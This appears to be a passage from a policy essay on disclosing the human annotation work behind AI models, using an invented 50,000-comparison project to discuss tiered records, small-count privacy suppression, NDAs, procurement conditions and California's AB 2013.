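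In 2022 the main conferences in the field introduced a checklist with questions about annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in reporting, which kept improving afterwards but more slowly than before. Another conference had adopted a similar checklist a year earlier, so some authors may already have changed their habits. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a good form alone will be enough.

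Companies have tried some of these ideas. Miceli and colleagues mention pilot projects at Google and IBM, and Partnership on AI's *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind* reports that DeepMind adopted the sourcing recommendations as standard practice. The Transparency Index results suggest that little of what companies record this way reaches the public.

### An invented record for 50,000 comparisons

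A record can have levels of access between public and secret. Suppose a developer buys 50,000 preference comparisons about family conflicts from a crowdwork platform and an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Of the 500 workers, 212 are in Kenya, 140 in the Philippines, 118 in the United States, 27 in Ireland and 3 in Malta. The developer could divide the record into three tiers.

| Tier | Who can read it | Contents |
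|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Names of both vendors and of the model; workers' countries; pay range of $3 to $38 an hour, counting reading and waiting time; one-page summary of the guidelines |
| Auditor-only | Auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement | All four dated versions of the guidelines; managers' answers to questions; every judgement with a worker number; 4,000 rejected judgements with reasons; a 27% disagreement rate on 5,000 pairs that two people judged |
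| Sealed | An independent keyholder | Names and contact details that match the worker numbers |

With the auditor-only tier, an auditor could find out why the chatbot became cautious, which nobody can learn by testing it. Suppose the rule against diagnosing absent people first appeared in version 3 of the guidelines, halfway through the project. The auditor looks only at people who worked on both halves and finds that, on similar pairs, they chose the cautious answer 46% of the time before the rule and 58% afterwards. The rise can't be due to new workers, and if it isn't due to the rejected judgements either, the rule probably caused it.

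The auditor could check whether the record is true without needing anyone's name, by interviewing randomly chosen workers through the keyholder. The vendor wouldn't learn who was interviewed.

A worker number still identifies only an account, and people may share an account for innocent reasons. The Syrian workers in the study by Miceli and colleagues had to share accounts because of software limits, and they counted their own work in a spreadsheet that any colleague could change.

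The developer could also rewrite the record later. To guard against this, it could publish a hash on the day training begins, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If anybody later changed even one word of the guidelines, the file would no longer match the hash. A match would not show that the record was accurate in the first place. Shen and colleagues discuss more ambitious cryptographic methods, which could prove that a developer trained a model only on data it had committed to beforehand.

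### Three workers in Malta

The public tier could reveal what one of the three people in Malta earns. Suppose it lists the number of workers and their average pay for each country, and the Maltese average is $19 an hour. The three hourly rates then add up to $57. If two of the workers earn $16 and $18 and tell each other so, they can work out that the third earns $23.

Records about small groups can also reveal their members' opinions. If the record shows that every judgement from the three workers in Malta favoured the same answer about abortion, a neighbour who knows that Maria does this work also knows what she chose, without having to work out which of the three she is.

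The usual remedy is to suppress small counts, such as those below ten. Deleting the Maltese row isn't enough, because the total is 500 and the other four countries add up to 497, so anyone can work out that Malta has three workers. The developer could instead merge two rows into "Ireland and Malta, 30 workers" and publish one average for both. The reader loses little detail, since three people are 0.6% of the workforce. Merging fails if the vendor publishes the Irish figure somewhere else, so one party should prepare all the public tables.

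How often the problem arises depends on the project. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, an average of about 720 per country. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) drew on 599 people in more than 20 countries, an average of fewer than 30 per country, and some countries may well have had only two or three.

The Transparency Index's threshold for naming a country, 25% of the workers, is cruder. In the invented project, it would hide the United States, which has 118 workers (23.6%), although nobody could identify one person in a group that size. A threshold based on the number of workers protects them just as well and hides less.

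Vendors could abuse a small-count rule, though. If a vendor split the 500 workers into 50 projects of ten people, with workers from at least two countries in each, every country would fall below the threshold in every project. Counting workers across all of a model's projects would prevent this.

### Proposals for new rules

Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee want to limit confidentiality agreements to proprietary data, and they call for laws that require companies to reveal who trains their AI and under what conditions. One Kenyan data labeller told their organisation, Equidem, that he couldn't share anything with his family because of his NDA. The weak point of their proposal is the word "proprietary", which a vendor could apply even to the length of a shift. A safer law would list what workers may always discuss, such as pay, hours, their health and the general nature of the job, and would also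 let them answer an approved auditor's questions about guidelines.

Dias argues for openness about vendors and their clients. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in February 2026 that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen, which supplied a secret unit called Big Safari. On another platform, Telus, Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage for a client the listing didn't name.

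Publishing a list of a developer's vendors would let a union connect a platform's pay figures with that developer. Telling workers who the client is would let them turn down work they object to. This is riskier for the developer than publishing the list, since hundreds of people would know about an unreleased product. The developer could wait to tell workers until the product comes out, but by then they could no longer refuse the work.

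Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that researchers give access to the guidelines for every annotation task. Researchers have less to lose from this than companies with competitors, so a public summary is a more realistic demand for developers. Even one sentence can be informative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the instructions asked people to follow their own opinions, not an external rubric. Readers can tell from this whose standards the data reflects, which isn't clear from OpenAI's whole entry on human-made data in its EU summary.

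The middle tier of the invented record would give auditors the full guidelines in confidence, as Casper and colleagues recommend. A developer could offer this access voluntarily, but it would then choose the auditor and could withdraw the offer after an unwelcome report.

Governments that buy AI could also make such a record a condition of purchase. A health ministry that wants a chatbot for patients could ask for the auditor-only tier before it signs, and keep the right to cancel if the record turns out to be false. This requirement may not need a new law, but it would affect only developers that want the contract, and a ministry with a tight budget may prefer the cheapest offer to the best-documented one.

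A new law would apply to everyone, but a bill can lose much of its content before it passes. California's AB 2013 originally required "a description" of training data. After companies objected, legislators reduced this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give ranges instead of exact figures, as Shen and colleagues explain. The California Labor Federation supported the bill out of concern for employees whom AI systems evaluate, not for the people who train those systems. A bill on data work would need supporters who care specifically about data work.

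### Objections and replies

#### Trade secrets

In 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its training methods and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. A tiered record would address much of the concern about competitors, because they would see a headcount and a summary but not the rubrics. Vendors' names are less of a secret than developers suggest, since SOMO identified 30 of them from public information. Tiering wouldn't resolve the free-speech argument, which applies to any compulsory public statement, however short.

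#### Cost

Some DeepMind researchers worried about the money and time that the sourcing guidelines would take, according to Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps*. The added cost is modest for the invented project. At $3 each, 50,000 comparisons cost $150,000. A second opinion on 5,000 pairs adds $15,000, and 80 hours of record-keeping at $50 an hour adds $4,000. Together these raise the cost by about 13%. Most of the increase pays for measuring disagreement, which the developer may want to do anyway.

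AI could reduce the clerical work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent €8,300, about €4 per paper, using a model to extract information from 1,995 candidate papers. In a test on other papers, the model matched the researchers' agreed labels 80% of the time, roughly as often as two of the researchers agreed with each other before discussing their answers. That's good enough for a first draft, but someone would still have to check it, and a model can't recover rules that nobody saved.

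The more serious problem is that the work of documentation can fall on a supplier's staff while the client benefits. At Alamo, a team leader described going from documenting nothing to documenting everything, while the main client kept asking for more. Alamo's staff did most of the writing. A rule that requires records should therefore also require the client to pay for the time spent writing them.

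#### Gaming

Published guidelines could help people get around a chatbot's limits, as Surge's rule about burglary would. Users can find such loopholes by trial and error, but a published rule makes that unnecessary. The exact boundary for dangerous subjects belongs in the auditor-only tier.

Developers can also mislead the public by publishing a summary of admirable principles while workers follow different instructions. An auditor can catch this by comparing the summary with the full instructions, and both with what randomly chosen workers remember. Without an audit, the summary provides little evidence of the instructions workers follow.

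#### Harm to workers

A record can expose the people in it, and *CrowdWorkSheets* warns dataset creators that publishing workers' personal characteristics carries this risk. Suppressing counts and sealing names removes most of the risk. Companies should also avoid collecting sensitive facts that they don't need. For example, they have little reason to record workers' politics when the task is judging spreadsheets, though politics may matter for judgements about abortion.

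Disclosure could also lead to job losses. A developer that had to publish a wage of $3 an hour in Kenya might move the work elsewhere instead of raising the wage. If the rule covered every country, the developer would have less reason to leave, because moving wouldn't hide low pay. It might still choose a richer country and hire fewer people. A notice period or severance pay would help those who lost their jobs, but workers in Nairobi could reasonably want a say before anyone publishes figures on their behalf.

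### Three ways that disclosure fails

Shen and colleagues at Stanford argue that transparency rules fail in three ways. A specification gap means the required information isn't enough for the rule's purpose. An enforcement gap means nobody makes companies comply or checks whether what they publish is true. An impact gap means accurate information changes nothing.

Judged by these tests, the proposals do quite differently:

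| Proposal | Specification | Enforcement | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower NDAs | Enough for pay and conditions, but not for guidelines | Helps to enforce other rules | Workers benefit directly |
| Named vendors | Useful only with other records | Easy to check against invoices | Small for consumers, larger for unions and reporters |
| Published summary of guidelines | Partial | Fails without an auditor | Some, if reporters or rivals compare summaries |
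| Auditor access to the full record | Passes | Passes if auditors interview workers | Depends on what follows a bad report |
| Conditions in public procurement | Depends on the terms | Passes if the buyer checks | Strong where the buyer is important |

#### The specification gap

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels and match each purpose with the lowest level that would serve it. Level 1 is documentation, either of the data (1a) or of its supply chain (1b), including vendors, contracts, and who the data workers were and what they earned. Level 2 is access to the data, which can mean checking whether one document is in it, seeing a sample, or seeing everything. A person who suspects that a model learned from their private emails needs level 2, because a general statement about personal data won't show whether those emails were included.

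They consider level 1b sufficient for data workers. It would let customers choose AI made by fairly paid people and help regulators look for child labour or forced labour. They want the law to require this detailed information, but the only purpose they list for worker information is labour protection. A law that followed that list closely might require disclosure of wages but not of the guidelines, so it would help labour audits much more than provenance audits.

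The pay range in the invented public tier also gives too little information to judge whether pay is fair. A range of $3 to $38 is accurate even if 499 people earn $3 and one person earns $38. A reader would need the median for each country, or the share of workers who earn less than a local living wage.

#### The enforcement gap

People often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels on food, so Shen and colleagues examined how well those labels have worked. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products gave wrong amounts of vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

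These figures show that compulsory labels can often be wrong, and that an agency can learn this and still stop checking. They concern only two vitamins that can break down in storage, so they don't show that half of all food labels are worthless. A count of injunctions also leaves out any warning letters the FDA sent.

AI is easier to police than food in that there are fewer disclosures to check. American food regulators face hundreds of thousands of claims, while the AI Accountability Lab counted 126 training summaries under the EU's AI Act, including the missing ones, so a small office could look at all of them. But AI disclosures are harder to verify. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, whereas only payroll records or the raters themselves can show what a chatbot's raters earned.

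Narrower NDAs matter for enforcement because workers who fear breaking an NDA are less likely to report a false record. Suppose a vendor has overstated the pay of 50 people. If each has a 5% chance of complaining, there is a 92% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If fear of an NDA cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to 22%. A single complaint would give an inspector a reason to check the payroll, though it wouldn't prove that the record is false.

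The California law that officials would use to enforce AB 2013 sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, which a large developer would hardly notice. Competitors sometimes have more reason to act than officials do. In 2014, the juice maker POM Wonderful won a Supreme Court ruling that let it sue Coca-Cola over a drink that contained very little pomegranate. A developer that pays its raters well might sue a rival that falsely claims to, but a developer with something to hide in its own supply chain would probably not sue.

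#### The impact gap

Even an accurate record may have no effect. Shen and colleagues point out that American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which don't protect them from predatory loans. Few people would read a provenance record before using a chatbot, and those who did might have little choice. Appen has supplied Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, so a customer who objected to Appen couldn't easily avoid it by switching among them.

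Disclosure rules can also have unintended effects. When American law began to require a warning about sesame, some food makers added sesame to their products, because declaring an ingredient that was really there carried little risk. Similarly, a developer could name every vendor it had ever used, so that readers couldn't tell which ones mattered. Requiring developers to state each vendor's share of the judgements would prevent this.

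Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else. Data workers are another good audience, because knowing what a project pays helps them decide whether to take it. Large buyers have the most influence over developers. If an audit report shows that no doctor saw a chatbot's rules on medication, a health ministry can refuse to pay for the chatbot until a doctor has seen them, whereas a patient can only stop using it.
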